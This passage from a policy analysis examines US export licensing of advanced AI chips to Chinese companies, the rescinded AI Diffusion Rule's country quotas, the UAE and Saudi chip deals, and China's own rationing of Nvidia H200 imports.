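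The approvals are large compared with other limits in the controls. Alibaba's 75,000 H200s would have an aggregate TPP of about 1.2 billion, roughly 99 times the amount a Chinese company can rent abroad without a licence under the November 2026 rule. AMD's approvals in the table total 300,000 chips. AMD would need to have sold at least 600,000 of the same chip for use in the United States before applying to ship them all within the 50% cap.

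### The ceiling of 75,000 chips

Seven of the ten approvals in the table are for exactly 75,000 chips, and none is for more. Alibaba asked for far more and received 75,000, while Baidu and BYD asked for fewer and received their full requests. BIS seems to have applied a ceiling, even though the January rule doesn't mention one.

The ceiling can't have applied to a corporate group's total purchases, because Tencent, ByteDance and Didi each have approval for more than 75,000 chips. A separate ceiling for each supplier would explain this. Tencent, for example, could then buy 75,000 from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD. Its requests came to exactly 150,000, which suggests that someone involved knew the limit before applying.

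BIS may instead have set the ceiling for each legal entity. AMD's approvals for Tencent and ByteDance name the subsidiaries Oriental Power Holdings and Beijing Zitiao Network Technology, while Nvidia's approvals name other companies in the same groups. A ceiling for each entity would produce the same totals.

Didi, the ride-hailing company, is a better test of whether the ceiling applies to each entity or each supplier. The same Didi company probably appears in both approvals, although Hindustan Times gives the full name of Nvidia's customer (Beijing Didi Infinity Technology and Development) and only "Beijing DiDi" for AMD's. If it is the same company, it got 99,780 chips, which a ceiling for each entity would rule out. A ceiling for each supplier is therefore more likely. Either way, Tencent and ByteDance had twice the allowance because they ordered from both suppliers.

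A fixed ceiling gives companies no reason to inflate their requests, since asking for 950,000 chips gets them no more than asking for 75,000. But it does give a company that would prefer to buy only from Nvidia a reason to order from AMD as well, or to apply through a subsidiary if BIS allows it.

The ceiling also leaves chips with companies that may not need them most. Didi has approval for more chips than Alibaba, one of China's main AI developers, which asked for nearly a million. If Didi had chips to spare, Alibaba might pay to use them, which the January rule would allow if Alibaba was on the list of remote users and passed the screening. The ceiling would then give Didi a share of the profit but have little effect on what the chips were used for. If Didi kept the chips for its own work, the ceiling would shift computing power from Alibaba's projects to Didi's.

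### Refusals for data centres outside China

HeadTopics also reports that BIS rejected applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. No other account of the records confirms this, and HeadTopics gets at least one detail wrong, the date the Pentagon added Tencent to its list. The claim is plausible, though, because the January rule keeps the presumption of denial for such applications.

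If the refusals are real and the 3.44 million chips requested include the 1.1 million for South-East Asia, BIS approved about 38% of the chips that companies wanted to send to China itself, a higher share than the overall approval rate. Some of Alibaba's 950,000 may also have been for sites abroad, in which case BIS cut its order for China by less than the 8% figure suggests.

The refusals would also mean that BIS approved chips for ByteDance in China but refused them for the same company in South-East Asia. The January rule doesn't explain why the chips would be more dangerous in Malaysia, where the Chinese government has less power over the people running the data centre. One practical difference is that chips going to China have to pass through the United States for testing and the tariff.

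### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, the committee found that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD have approval for a combined 272,000 chips, or 30.9% of the total. All four were on the Pentagon's 1260H list when the committee published the records.

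Only Tencent, which the Pentagon listed in January 2025, was on the Pentagon's list when BIS made its decisions. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, soon withdrew that version of the list, and added them again in June, after the period that the records cover. Counting only companies on the list at the time of the decisions, the share is 17%.

The dates don't fully excuse the approvals for the other three. The February list could have alerted Commerce to the Pentagon's concerns about them, even without a formal listing. Tencent's case is clearer because Commerce had ample notice. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) points out that Tencent was already listed before either of its suppliers applied.

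The January rule excludes companies on the Entity List and those that meet the export regulations' own definition of a military user, but it doesn't mention the 1260H list. BIS may therefore have followed its rules when it approved Tencent. The approval still raises the question of why BIS accepted a buyer that another department considered a Chinese military company.

Commerce's public answers don't explain what weight, if any, officials gave to the list. Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that the department said its licensing follows the January rule, including its extra national-security requirements. A spokesperson also told the New York Times that several agencies take part in licensing decisions, according to Dhar.

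The second reply may be more important than it seems, because the Defense Department, which maintains the 1260H list, is among the agencies that can review an application. Commerce's decision looks less careless if the department supported Tencent's licences and worse if it objected and was overruled, though the department may also have said nothing.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubted that Commerce had done any serious security review, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The records give some reason for concern, but they can't confirm his view because they list approvals without showing how carefully officials considered them.

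The committee's emphasis on listed companies can also give a misleading picture of risk. ByteDance has approval for as many chips as Tencent but wasn't among the four companies the committee singled out. Being on the Pentagon's list is a poor indicator of how powerful a model a company might train or how well it would protect that model from theft.

### What the records leave out

The published figures list buyers and quantities but not the reasons for the decisions, so it is unclear whether BIS approved 8% of Alibaba's request because of the ceiling, the company's military links, the location of its data centres or some other reason. In Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, Nvidia described the approvals as subject to "strict conditions and limited volumes", but the conditions could differ between licences and from the general rule.

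The figures also don't show what the buyers planned to do with the chips. BYD might use them for driver-assistance software and Tencent for a language model, but a company's main business is only a rough guide to how it will use them. The applications may not have helped officials much either. According to the committee, every application described the risk of diversion as "low". These included an April 2026 request to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, a company with ties to Megaspeed, which US authorities were investigating over possible chip smuggling. Nvidia has said it never shipped an H200 to Lettall, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Many of Nvidia's applications also named possible installers, including New Matrix and Maginfra, whose offices reporters later found empty.

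If every applicant gives the same answer, officials can't use it to tell applicants apart. This is consistent with a proof by Jehiel and colleagues that questionnaires won't identify dangerous buyers.

The records also don't show deliveries. EconoTimes notes that BIS marked the approved transactions "Approved, not shipped", and in July Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China. The figure of 879,868 chips therefore measures what the US government was willing to allow by May, and can't be added to estimates of China's computing power.

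BIS had warned about this kind of misreading before. The committee behind the 2026 release, which RedState called unprecedented, had also published licence data in 2021 on two other Chinese companies, the telecoms company Huawei and the chip maker SMIC. The data showed that BIS had approved 301 licences, worth almost $103 billion, for their suppliers, even though both companies were under trade restrictions. BIS responded to the release by saying that no one could tell from the approvals alone whether its policy worked or what the companies had received. According to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*, it also complained that "an arbitrary snapshot in time" could politicise licensing.

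BIS had an interest in playing down embarrassing figures, but its point about shipments was sound and applies even more strongly to the 2026 records. Its objection to publication is weaker, because without the records outsiders would not have known that BIS apparently gave some buyers twice the allowance of others, or that it approved Tencent's full request while the company was on the Pentagon's list. In 2026 the Commerce Department instead called the disclosure evidence of its transparency with Congress.

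## Country quotas and negotiated deals

The US government has tried two ways of dividing AI chips among countries that aren't under an arms embargo. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a formula that gave most countries the same quota. The Trump administration abandoned the formula four months later and negotiated with individual governments, including those of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

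When BIS formally rescinded the formula, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in November 2026, it acknowledged that the rule "has never been enforced", The Vanguard USA reports. The formula is still a useful comparison for the Gulf deals, and its details show how much a national quota can leave undecided.

### Three groups of countries

The first group consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in this group. Buyers based in these countries could get chips with few restrictions. Buyers from Country Group D:5 and Macau faced a presumption of denial, and every other country fell into a middle group. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025) gives India, Israel, Poland and the UAE as examples of the middle group, and compares the system to the Allies' rationing in the First World War.

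Each country in the middle group had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s (Mayer Brown, 2025). This total covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027. According to the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS would count only the chips it licensed for each country from the start of 2025. It would presume approval until the total reached the quota and refuse applications after that. A government that gave the US government suitable assurances could have its quota raised by up to 100%.

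Under a separate exception for small orders, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group couldn't multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

BIS's running total covered only licensed chips, so small orders under the exception apparently didn't count against a country's quota. Ten unrelated companies that each bought the maximum it allowed for three years would together have received about 51,000 H100s, slightly more than their country's entire quota.

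### Who would have filled a national quota

Suppose two companies in a middle-group country each want 40,000 H100s, but the quota has room for only one order. The provisions on country quotas contain no method for choosing between them, such as an auction, a ranking by use or a preference for local firms. If both applications are acceptable, BIS approves the first and has fewer than 10,000 H100s left for the second.

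The country quotas would have worked much like a queue, except that BIS would have counted chips when it granted a licence, not when the company applied. A company that filed first could still lose its place if reviewing departments had questions about a shareholder and a rival's simpler application was approved in the meantime. BIS also planned to publish a running total for each country, so companies could have seen when they needed to hurry.

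Every application had to include a purchase order or an equivalent contract, though the contract could depend on BIS granting the licence. BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered. This would have discouraged the inflated applications that quotas often attract, but it favoured companies that already had finance, a site and a supplier willing to sign. When chips are scarce, the supplier chooses whose order to accept, so Nvidia would in effect have decided who could apply for much of a country's quota.

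None of this has much to do with how a company would use the chips. The queue would have changed how the chips were used only if the two companies in the example had different plans or different rules about their tenants.

National quotas limited where chips could be installed more than who could use them, and a country's quota wasn't reserved for its own companies. BIS explained in a question-and-answer page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, that chips approved under a licence counted against the quota of the country where they would be installed. An American company without special status that built a data centre in India would therefore have used up part of India's quota. An Indian company could have built a data centre in Kenya under Kenya's quota and run the machines from Mumbai.

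### How trusted operators escaped the quota

Instead of relying on the quota, the largest buyers could apply to become validated end users, data-centre operators that BIS had approved in advance. The status came in two forms, universal and national.

Universal status was open to companies based in the United States or one of the 18 allies. One approval let them build almost anywhere outside the D:5 countries and Macau, as long as they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power in the allied group and put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. An operator therefore needed at least three chips in the allied group for every one it installed in the middle group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

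The 7% limit was loose for the biggest operators. An operator with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could have put 70,000 in India, well above India's quota for everyone else. Any operator with more than about 713,000 H100s could have exceeded a country's quota on its own.

Companies from the middle group could apply for national status, but they needed a separate approval for each country. In an example from Hughes Hubbard & Reed, a Mumbai company that wanted to run data centres in Kenya and Israel would have had to apply twice, and each approval would have had its own limit. That limit started at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose to 5.064 billion in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. By then, one approved company could have had 6.4 times as much computing power in Kenya as the quota allowed for all the country's unapproved companies combined.

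| Route | Main users | Limit | H100 equivalent | Uses the country's quota? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Small buyers outside D:5 and Macau | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | Apparently not |
| Ordinary licence | Middle-group buyers without operator status | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| National operator | Companies from the middle group | 5.064 billion TPP per company per country in 2027 | 320,000 | No |
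| Universal operator | Companies from the United States and allies | 7% of the company's computing power per country | Depends on the company | No |

In BIS's example, a company called ABC starts with no special status, and each chip BIS licenses for it uses up part of the host country's quota. Once ABC becomes a national operator, it no longer needs licences, and its chips count towards a separate limit for the company.

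The quota would therefore have mattered most to companies, universities or public bodies that wanted more than 1,700 H100s a year but couldn't get operator status. They would have competed for about 50,000 H100s in each country while much larger operators built data centers there.

American companies also had an easier route to approval. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), an official notice to exporters, describes an "intensive application process" for both universal and national operators. But BIS aimed to decide complete universal applications within 30 days and promised to add no requirements beyond the published ones. National applicants could face extra requirements depending on their location. They also needed an arrangement between their government and Washington, so the biggest allocations in the middle group depended on diplomacy even under the formula. Hughes Hubbard & Reed point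 out that nobody had defined this arrangement.

### The conditions on use and security

Operator status, much more than the quotas, would have affected how companies used and protected the chips. Operators had to meet the US government's cybersecurity standard for highly sensitive cloud services, and an accredited outside firm had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and either a permanent guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

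Operators had to report twice a year how many chips they held at each facility. National operators also had to give BIS a list of their customers and explain how they could prove that the chips were still in the approved country. One suggested method was to measure how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers, since a chip moved far away would take longer to respond.

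The rule also required operators to get permission before training, outside the allied group, the most advanced closed models, whose weights their developers keep private. They also needed permission to rent out computing power for a company from outside the group to train such a model. They could fine-tune one, meaning train it further for a particular purpose, if this took no more than 25% of the computation used for the original training, and they could run finished models for customers. A separate condition barred work that helped governments censor people or surveil them unlawfully.

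Under these terms, a data centre in a middle-group country could have held the weights of a top closed model only if a company from the allied group owned or operated it. A local firm that owned and ran its own data centre could not have stored them for the same tenant, however good its security was.

An ordinary licence within the quota didn't automatically come with these requirements, although BIS could add conditions to individual licences. The rule was therefore strictest with the operators that got the most chips. That makes sense if the main danger is a very large cluster training a frontier model, and BIS did give the spread of the "largest clusters" as a reason for the quotas. But it is less suited to stopping a small company from passing its chips to someone else.

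### Objections to the formula

In a fact sheet (White House, 2025), the Biden administration argued that the AI Diffusion Rule would keep the world's AI on "American rails" and simplify licensing for large and small orders. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule also aimed to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The rule's location limits would have served that aim directly.

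The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would drop the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation. According to the research firm Kharon, BIS also thought the requirements would harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

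Equal quotas are a poor measure of what countries need. India has about 1.4 billion people and Israel about 10 million, but each would have had about 50,000 H100s. That is one for every 28,000 people in India and one for every 200 in Israel. Population is also a poor guide to demand for AI chips, but many small countries would never have used their full quota, while a single large project could have exhausted another country's.

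Defenders of the rule could reply that the quota was a minimum for countries with no special arrangement. Assurances could double it, and chips bought by approved operators didn't count towards it. This reply is strong for countries that could attract American cloud companies, but weaker for governments that wanted their own companies to own the data centres, because those companies needed national status and therefore a deal with Washington. Even doubled, India's quota would have allowed only one H100 for every 14,000 people.

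Another objection was that buyers who reached the limit would turn to Chinese suppliers. The rule could have made this more likely by forcing operators to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, since an approved operator had to show that its supply chain didn't depend on Chinese AI chips or advanced networking equipment. Hughes Hubbard & Reed expected that many applicants would have to cut ties to China, at least in AI.

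The example of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, suggests that this pressure can work in Washington's favour. G42 had worked with China's Huawei. In 2024 it agreed to use American instead of Chinese technology as part of a $1.5 billion investment deal with Microsoft, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. But G42 got a lot in return. A company with no prospect of operator status would have had less reason to give up a Chinese supplier.

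The objection also depends on whether Chinese companies have chips to sell abroad. Silicon describes Huawei's AI chips in 2024 as mainly for use in China. If that had remained true until 2027, buyers who ran out of quota would have had few other suppliers. If Chinese exports had grown, a quota set three years in advance could have led those buyers to choose Chinese chips. Because BIS never enforced the rule, there is no evidence of what buyers would have done.

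Hughes Hubbard & Reed note that some commentators thought the rule would mostly redirect American chip sales rather than reduce them. That seems right for the period when supply was short, since Nvidia could sell Microsoft a chip it couldn't sell to a company in Poland. The rule would then have cost Nvidia little, and foreign data-centre companies would have borne most of the burden.

The rule formally remained in the regulations for 18 months after the announcement. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditor to examine the legal status of the press release that had suspended it. In the meantime, BIS enforced an older and narrower licence requirement. Under that requirement, buyers in India and Poland, who had faced a quota, generally needed no licence for their location, while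 buyers in the Gulf still needed one.

### Deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

American companies have needed licences to send advanced AI chips to parts of the Middle East since October 2023, largely because US officials feared that Chinese companies would get the chips through the region. In 2024, BIS offered data centres there an early version of operator status, which required them to disclose their customers and accept inspections, and could also require assurances from their governments. The US government was thus already negotiating over access before the Trump administration took office.

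In May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. According to press reports, it would allow up to 500,000 advanced chips a year into the UAE, with about a fifth going to G42 and most of the rest to American companies operating there. If all the chips had been H100s, one year's supply would have been ten times the UAE's three-year quota under the AI Diffusion Rule, and the multiple would have been higher still because the chips were newer and more powerful than H100s.

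The US government licensed much smaller quantities. On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department announced that G42 and Humain, a Saudi company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300s. Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025) gives an estimated value of $1 billion for the deals.

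An approval for 35,000 GB300s would be 2.5 times the UAE's quota under the old formula, if a GB300 matches the best Nvidia chip in the comparison by Del Sozzo and colleagues. That chip has 3.54 times the TPP of an H200, so 35,000 of them come to 1.96 billion TPP, or about 124,000 H100s. But G42 might not have needed the quota, because a national operator could have had 1.58 billion TPP installed in the country by the end of 2025 and 2.69 billion by the middle of 2026.

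G42's licence was roughly what an approved company could have received under the AI Diffusion Rule. The reported framework would allow far more. G42's share would be 100,000 chips a year, which at GB300 performance is equivalent to about 354,000 H100s. That is more in one year than a national operator could have accumulated under the rule by 2027.

The deals also involved matters unrelated to chip security. The November approvals came during the Saudi crown prince's first visit to Washington since 2018. On that visit, he raised a pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to $1 trillion. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, connected his company's approval with Emirati investment in America. Negotiators can trade export approvals for better safeguards, but also for money or diplomatic support. An outsider who sees only the final number of chips can't tell which they got.

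Observer reports that both licences came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and that Commerce planned to monitor compliance. In its description, the department didn't specify whether either company had to certify its security, disclose its tenants or keep out particular kinds of work. The public text of the AI Diffusion Rule included all three requirements.

### The UAE's list of approved names

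In July 2026, BIS largely stopped reviewing individual chip sales to the UAE's most important buyers, under terms published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* describes as generally reserved for close allies and partners. Exporters still need a licence to send advanced AI chips there unless the company taking final delivery and every end user are on a list of approved recipients.

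The list has three parts:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its cloud business, Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries.

G42 and Core42 have 270 days to become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. BIS doesn't say in the rule's introduction what becoming a US company involves. Moving a headquarters on paper would do little to change who runs the data centres. A real transfer of ownership or management to the United States could matter more, because American authorities could more easily question the people responsible and punish them for violations.

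BIS announced that it "intends to favorably review" applications to send chips and servers to the UAE involving MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment company that isn't on the list. MGX's suppliers must still apply, but they have reason to expect approval. Applications "involving" MGX might include projects where it is only an investor. If so, other companies have a reason to bring it in as a partner even if it adds nothing to their security.

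These terms give the listed companies a large commercial advantage, whatever part Emirati investment in the Trump family's company played in them. A listed company can get chips faster than a rival that has to apply for each sale. Even an American AI company that isn't listed, such as Anthropic, would have to ask for approval before it could receive chips in the UAE without a licence.

A company that wants to join the list applies for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. BIS considers the applicant's ability to comply with the rules and its record of doing so, along with national security and foreign policy. According to National Law Review, the process is "undefined" and will probably limit the immediate benefits for some private companies.

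The procedure apparently leaves out the Departments of Defense and Energy, which can take part in ordinary licensing. Each decision also matters more, because it makes repeated purchases possible instead of a single batch. BIS nevertheless expected the whole rule, which also covers military and space equipment, to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year.

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. It refers to the May 2025 framework but omits the reported total of 500,000 and G42's share of it. The list also doesn't set a security standard for data centres like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule. The two governments may have agreed on such terms elsewhere, but an exporter or rival company can't find them in the regulation.

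In November 2026, BIS issued a rule that again requires licences for the UAE, with an exception for preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight. The rule was probably meant to keep an existing requirement in force rather than to reverse policy. The AI Diffusion Rule contained a worldwide licence requirement that BIS mostly ignored but still applied to top-tier chips going to the UAE. When BIS rescinded that rule, it had to write a separate requirement for the UAE to keep licensing those exports.

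The same rescission removed the small-order exception, the operator programme and the controls on model weights. An unlisted UAE company therefore has no published allowance of 1,700 H100s a year and cannot gain operator status by meeting published security standards, so it needs a licence or a place on the list.

### Who runs the data centres and who rents them

The Gulf deals often put American tenants in data centres that local companies own or help to build. Humain plans a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. G42 is a central partner in Stargate UAE, a 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi whose other partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. Counting these projects' chips by owner would overstate how much Saudi and Emirati users benefit from them.

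The choice of owner affects what the chips are used for if, for example, Humain would keep some for Saudi customers and Oracle would rent them all to xAI. A Saudi tenant might build an Arabic-language service, process government records or train its own model, so knowing the data-centre company's nationality isn't enough to determine the use.

The owner can affect security even when the tenant stays the same, because it usually controls who enters the building and hires the staff who maintain the machines. An American cloud company with large operations at home also has a lot to lose if BIS punishes it, which should make it less willing to sell chips illegally or rent them to a banned customer. But G42 and Humain also have strong reasons to comply, because they need American chips for years of planned expansion.

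Putting an American company in charge doesn't remove the risk that the host government will seize the chips. Police in Abu Dhabi could enter a Microsoft data centre as easily as one owned by G42. The AI Diffusion Rule tried to reduce this risk by requiring plans to prevent seizure and by limiting the share of an operator's computing power in any one country to 7%. The limit wouldn't have stopped a government from taking the chips, but the operator would have kept the rest of its computing power.

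The two approaches differ most on training. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, approved operators in Saudi Arabia and the UAE could not have trained the most advanced closed models without BIS's permission, even for an American developer, though they could have run those models for customers. The July 2026 rule has no such restriction in its list of UAE recipients, and the announcement of the November 2025 licences mentions none. Any restriction on xAI or OpenAI training its next model in the Gulf would have to come from unpublished licence terms or another regulation.

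The July rule also leaves unclear whether tenants in the UAE count as end users. It requires "all end users" to be on the list, but BIS had long advised that renting out computing time isn't an export. If tenants do count, the list controls who can use the chips as well as who can hold them. Otherwise, G42 could receive chips without a licence and rent them to a local company that BIS has never approved.

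Chinese tenants face a clearer restriction. Being on the UAE list doesn't exempt a company from BIS's separate controls on end users and end uses, so G42's suppliers still need a licence if they know its data centre will rent Chinese companies more computing power than the November 2026 limit allows.

### Announced, licensed and delivered chips

People often discuss the Gulf's chips as if the largest announced number were already running. The three stages are far apart.

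| Stage | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced or reported | Up to 500,000 chips a year, about 100,000 of them for G42 | A 500-megawatt data centre for xAI, among other projects |
| Licensed in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
| Allowed without a licence since July 2026 | No published limit for listed recipients | No equivalent arrangement in the July rule |
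| Delivered | No figure in the licence announcement or the July rule | No figure in the licence announcement |

G42's 35,000 licensed chips were about a third of its reported share for one year. That figure excludes any chips that BIS may have licensed for American companies in the UAE. As with the licences for China, the approval isn't evidence that the chips were delivered. Peng Xiao welcomed the approval and described G42 as moving "from planning into execution".

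Since July 2026, licence records have been a less useful guide to chip exports to the UAE. Congress can publish the licence applications that BIS receives, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee did for China, but a listed company that buys chips without a licence files no application. Outsiders would need shipping records or the companies' own figures to find out how many chips had arrived, and records of arrivals wouldn't identify the tenants.

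## Rationing by the Chinese government and by chip makers

A US licence allows Nvidia to sell chips to a Chinese company, but China can still refuse to let them in, and Nvidia can decide not to ship them. A company can't receive more chips than the smallest of four amounts:

$$q \leq \min(D, L, I, S)$$

Here *q* is the number of chips delivered, *D* the number the company ordered, *L* the number the US government licensed, *I* the number the Chinese government will let in, and *S* the number the seller will supply. By August 2026, the US government had approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for ByteDance, but China had let only about 10,000 reach the company on the mainland. A larger US licence would not have increased deliveries. In November, Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China, which reduced *S* to zero, so a higher Chinese limit would not have increased deliveries either.

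China had already turned down chips that the US government was willing to let Nvidia sell. In April 2025, the US government blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China. It lifted the block after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. By late August, Nvidia had reportedly stopped making the chip because the Chinese government had banned it over security risks, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025).

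### China's approvals, one purchase at a time

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, decides on H200 purchases case by case. In early January 2026, Chinese customs authorities told agents that the chips could not enter the country. Later that month, China allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 of them, according to The Business Times' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports*. Other companies joined a queue, but it was unclear how officials would choose among them.

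Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department enforcement official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. In August, the Financial Times reported the first large deliveries, of about 10,000 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent in the preceding weeks. Every further order still needed the NDRC's approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The two deliveries came to about 5% of the 400,000 chips, so the January decision seems to have given permission only in principle.

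The Financial Times reported that the US had licensed each company to buy up to 100,000 H200s, while the licence records to May show no more than 75,000 Nvidia chips for any of the largest buyers. BIS may have raised the limit, or the newspaper's sources may have rounded up. On either figure, China had let in less than a seventh of the Nvidia chips the US allowed these two companies to buy.

Chinese regulators told companies they could send the rest of the chips to Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border, and use them there, according to The Standard's *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small shipments, FT reports* (2026). Hong Kong is one of the few places acceptable to both governments, because US rules treat it as part of China.

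But Hong Kong has too little data-centre capacity, so companies with permission to use the chips there could in practice only store most of them. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. A server with eight H200s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so running them all would take about 750 megawatts. Tom's Hardware puts the total capacity of Hong Kong's 47 data centres at about 581 megawatts, and a new cluster meant to ease the shortage won't open until 2029. ByteDance and Tencent have no data centres in Hong Kong, according to Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*.

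### How many H200s China received

Reports of the deliveries seem to conflict, partly because they describe different months and partly because they count different things.

| Date in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 24 February | A US official tells Congress that Nvidia has sold no H200s to China |
| 11 May | US licence records end, with the approved sales marked as not shipped |
| Mid-July | The head of BIS tells Congress that "very few" H200s have reached China |
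| Quarter to July | Sales to China make up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
| August | ByteDance and Tencent have about 10,000 each on the mainland |
| Quarter to 25 October | Nvidia reports $2.4 billion of sales to China |
| Early November | Several large internet companies have about 10,000 each; about 600,000 chips are in Hong Kong |
| 17 November | Nvidia announces that it has stopped shipping |

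The "very few" in July and the $2.4 billion in the next quarter are consistent if most deliveries began in late July or August. Eastland and Ford's report that China first allowed sales in the quarter ending in July supports this timing.

Nvidia hasn't published how many chips the $2.4 billion represents. It would be 80,000 at an assumed price of $30,000 each, 60,000 at $40,000, or 96,000 at $25,000. The $30,000 price is roughly in line with prices on China's unofficial market before they rose. CNA reports that an eight-chip server cost more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, in October 2026, three times as much as a year earlier. The earlier price works out at about $37,500 per chip, including the rest of the server.

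The number of H200s could be lower, because the $2.4 billion covers all licensed products of Nvidia's Hopper generation (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Chips sold to Chinese customers could also go outside the mainland. If five companies had received 10,000 chips each, about 30,000 of the estimated 80,000 would be left over, and some of those could be in Hong Kong.

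The sales figure Nvidia reported for the quarter probably excluded most of the Hong Kong stockpile. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, 7.5 times that figure. Nvidia also needs a US licence to send chips to Hong Kong. BIS had approved at most about 580,000 Nvidia chips by 11 May, based on subtracting AMD's known approvals from the total, so a licensed stockpile of 600,000 would have required further approvals after that date.

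### Which users China favours

China's limits make more sense as a way to divide work between foreign and Chinese chips. In July, officials reportedly told Chinese companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. The total might be less than 200,000. Officials wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model).

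Chinese chips are already good enough for much of this work. Training is harder to move to them, and most Chinese AI companies still rely on Nvidia for it, according to Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia. A small ration of H200s lets the leading developers keep training while leaving most of the market to Chinese chip makers.

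The research firm Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 66% in 2024 to 40% in 2025 and will fall to 8% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Part of the fall is due to American export controls rather than China's import limits. To protect domestic chip makers more directly, Chinese officials have also considered requiring companies to buy a quota of domestic chips before they can import foreign ones.

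Fear of tampering is another stated reason for the limits. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the H20. The government also barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips. Officials later let the country's leading AI companies train models on H200s, which seems inconsistent with this fear because those chips must pass through an American laboratory on their way to China. Officials may worry more about chips that handle government data, or they may have used security as a convenient argument for helping Huawei. Both aims would lead to much the same limits, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

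The two governments' rules select different users. In the example with three applicants, both A, the online shop, and B, the frontier developer, are eligible under the US rule. China's preference for training then makes B the most likely to get the chips, although its work causes more external harm than A's. American officials who worry about Chinese frontier models would probably have preferred A, but their licences left that choice to China.

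The companies each government approved differ in a similar way. The US government approved chips for the ride-hailing company Didi and the car maker BYD. DeepSeek isn't among the buyers in the largest known US approvals, but Chinese officials reportedly told it and other companies that they could buy H200s.

China's preference may affect use less than it seems to. A company that receives H200s for training can move its older Nvidia chips to inference, which leaves less work for Chinese chips. Officials could prevent this only by monitoring every chip the company owns.

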